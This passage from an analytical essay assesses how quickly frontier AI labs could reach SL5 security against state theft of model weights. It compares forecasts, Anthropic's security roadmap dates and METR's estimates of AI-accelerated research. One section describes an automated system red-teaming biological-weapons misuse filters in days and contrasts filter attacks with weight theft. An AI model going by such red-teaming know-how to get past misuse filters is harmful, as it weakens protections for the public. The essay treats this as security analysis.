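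Dean doesn't say how much of the year buildings, chips and staff would each take. By the rough estimates given earlier, new accelerators would take 23 months to reach a lab even if AI did the detailed design and verification instantly. So a lab could meet his deadline only if suitable chips were already on their way, or if it guarded ordinary chips well enough. His definition allows the second option because it specifies a result and doesn't require every item on the SL5 list.

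Two of his assumptions can now be compared with events. He expected the leading company to be slightly above SL3 by December 2026, but the assessments reported this month put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, so the labs may be starting slightly behind where he assumed. His assumption about hacking looks more accurate. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, an April 2026 review by forecasters who had worked on the original scenario, identified Mythos Preview as a close match for the hacking model in that scenario. The review didn't revisit the 12-month security estimate.

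The table compares the three forecasts.

| Forecast | Starting point | Finishing point | Time | Role of government | AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Security in 2024 | Measures against OC5 in place | Five years, as an example | Probably necessary | Not counted |
| Nevo, for IFP | Launch of a national effort | The option of SL5 | 2–3 years | Coordinates and pays for much of it | Some tools, with no estimate of time saved |
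| Dean | SL3 | 95% protection against a two-month attempt | About 12 months | Top priority | Superhuman at cybersecurity |

### Doubts about speed, and about SL5 itself

Dean also reports a larger poll, from an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Participants were asked whether it would take less than six months to bring an entire frontier AI effort to SL5 if the government made AI security its number one defence priority, with a budget of over $100 billion. Of the 27 people who answered, six agreed, fifteen disagreed and six were neutral. Someone who disagreed might have expected it to take eight months or ten years, so the poll is evidence against a very fast finish but not for any particular date.

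Twenty-one of the 27 participants thought that without such an effort, a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. Seventeen thought no company would achieve SL5 without a legal requirement or strong incentive and help from the government. Ladish gave a reason for this in his talk, guessing that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget and so put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage. The participants had chosen to attend an AI security workshop, though, so they may worry more than most security professionals.

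The sceptics among the experts RAND interviewed thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, AI can help a lab finish the SL5 list sooner, but the weights still won't be safe from such an operation. Others thought SL3 was enough, in which case the leading labs may be nearly done. RAND left out measures that would need novel research or might not be feasible, which makes its list easier to schedule but gives the sceptics no reason to change their minds.

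A lab could also shorten the programme by adopting a weaker version of each measure and calling the result SL5. For example, a network with a few exceptions to its isolation would take much less time to build than a fully isolated one. Any claim to have finished early therefore needs a serious test by outside attackers.

### Anthropic's dates

Anthropic's safety roadmap gives target dates and a log of changes, so readers can check the lab's progress against its schedule. The table compares the May 2026 version with the October version.

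| Goal | Target in May | Position on 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Broad hardening of internal systems | 1 July 2027 | Same date, with more work added |
| Prototype of research under extreme security | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | Broadly achieved |
| Automated red-teaming of misuse filters | 1 January 2027 | Achieved |
| Automated investigation of misuse | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Central records with AI monitoring | 1 January 2027 | Still open |

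In October Anthropic added data centre physical security and platform security to its hardening goal but kept the same target date. It added them because it is building more of its own data centres and running more software directly on its own machines. Keeping the date could mean that AI has made the work faster, but Anthropic has promised only a "strong majority" of the improvements on its list, so it could leave out the hardest ones and still meet the target.

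The later deadline gave the prototype about six months instead of six weeks. The "relevant resources" that Anthropic moved to hardening could have been engineers, computing power or managers' attention. Anthropic had some of the world's best AI models in May, but it didn't have enough of these resources for both the prototype and the hardening. That is modest evidence that AI had not yet ended the shortage of resources for security work.

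The dates also fit badly with Anthropic's own expectations. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time its AI can automate the work of large research teams, possibly in early 2027. The five examples it lists don't include the broad hardening goal, whose July target could fall several months after the company first needs the protection.

Anthropic chooses these goals, judges whether it has met them and redacts parts of the public version. It can also change the goals. It renamed a security project from "provable inference", which aimed for high assurance that nobody had tampered with a model's output, to "inference verification", since other methods can serve the same purpose. It also retired an alignment goal that was due on 1 October, after doing part of the work less extensively than it had intended. Such changes may be sensible, but they make it hard to say how often the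 company meets its original targets.

The roadmap shows what one company prioritized and which dates moved, but not how much time AI saved, because nobody knows how long the work would have taken without AI.

### Red-teaming in two days

The automated red-teaming system is the roadmap's clearest success. It took a day or two to do what had taken outsiders weeks to months, and Anthropic reported it more than two months before the deadline.

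The comparison covered eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filters, which gives the 24 results mentioned earlier. These results aren't independent, since a trick that beats one generation may well beat the next. The difference in working hours was also probably smaller than the difference in calendar time, because the system presumably worked around the clock, while outsiders could take part whenever they liked.

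More importantly, the system attacked filters that stop people from misusing a model, and didn't try to steal weights. An attacker can send a filter thousands of requests and immediately see whether each one worked, and a failed attempt does no damage. A realistic attempt to steal weights is slower and riskier because it may involve deceiving employees, getting into a building or breaking into systems that researchers are using.

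The result should carry over best to narrow barriers that a lab can copy and attack safely, such as the device that limits what leaves a weight enclave. A lab could test a new version of that device every few days instead of waiting months for an outside team, though it would still have to fix any flaws the tests found.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says the company relies on access controls, infrastructure hardening, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and insider-risk programmes, but gives no target dates for them. It also reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The company was also testing Aardvark, an AI agent that finds flaws in code and proposes patches.

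In 2026, OpenAI took weeks or months to isolate some of its research after the Hugging Face incident, even though it had excellent AI and a strong reason to hurry. But the work might have taken even longer without AI.

According to Nevo's plan for IFP, Google DeepMind intended to raise its security only to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Dean thought at the end of 2024 that an established company like Google might already have reached SL3 for its weights. Google may therefore have less left to do than younger labs, but neither source shows how fast it is improving its security.

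### What faster research says about security

OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown outsiders some figures on how much AI speeds up their research. The most detailed study of Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

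METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. On an index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models reduced this ratio to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

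*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts this several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Dean's table has AI doubling the pace of research in December 2026, so by that measure Anthropic is roughly on schedule.

METR's figure applies to progress on well-specified tasks. Some security work is well specified, such as translating a program that has good tests, but designing a network or deciding which employees to trust is not. Research also gives quick feedback, because a better model gets better scores, whereas a lab may not discover a security mistake until someone exploits it.

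OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed at different kinds of task, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

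The low figure is the more worrying one for security, because code that serves a model also handles its weights. A lab can't leave agents to write that code unsupervised. Agents may do much better at translating it, since they can compare the new program with the old one, and Sumner's agents had both tests and an expert to guide them. Monitoring a training run is a little like watching a network for intruders, but agents would probably do worse at the second task because intruders try to hide.

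Even a 25% success rate could help a lab's schedule. If agents finish a share a of equally long tasks and people do the rest at their old speed, the work goes

1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. That is 1.33 for a success rate of 25% and 1.85 for 46%. In the invented schedule with chips 18 months away, the software only had to go a third faster for the lab to gain the full six months. In practice, people also have to work out which of the agents' attempts succeeded, and checking code that runs near the weights might add three or four months. On the other hand, agents can save time on tasks that they can't finish alone.

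Faster research also means a lab needs to be secure sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Suppose a lab expects its models to be able to automate research in 24 months, and needs SL5 by then. If AI doubles the speed of the lab's research, it will need SL5 in 12 months instead. In the earlier invented schedules, a lab starting every track today would be 18 months late without AI's help and 30 months late with it. If its building and chips were already under way, it would be six months late without AI's help and 12 months late with it. If it had no building or chips to wait for, it would be six months late either way.

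These results depend heavily on how much faster the research goes. At 1.3 times the old speed, the low end of METR's range, the lab would need SL5 in about 18 months. If it didn't have to wait for a building or chips, it would be ready just in time.
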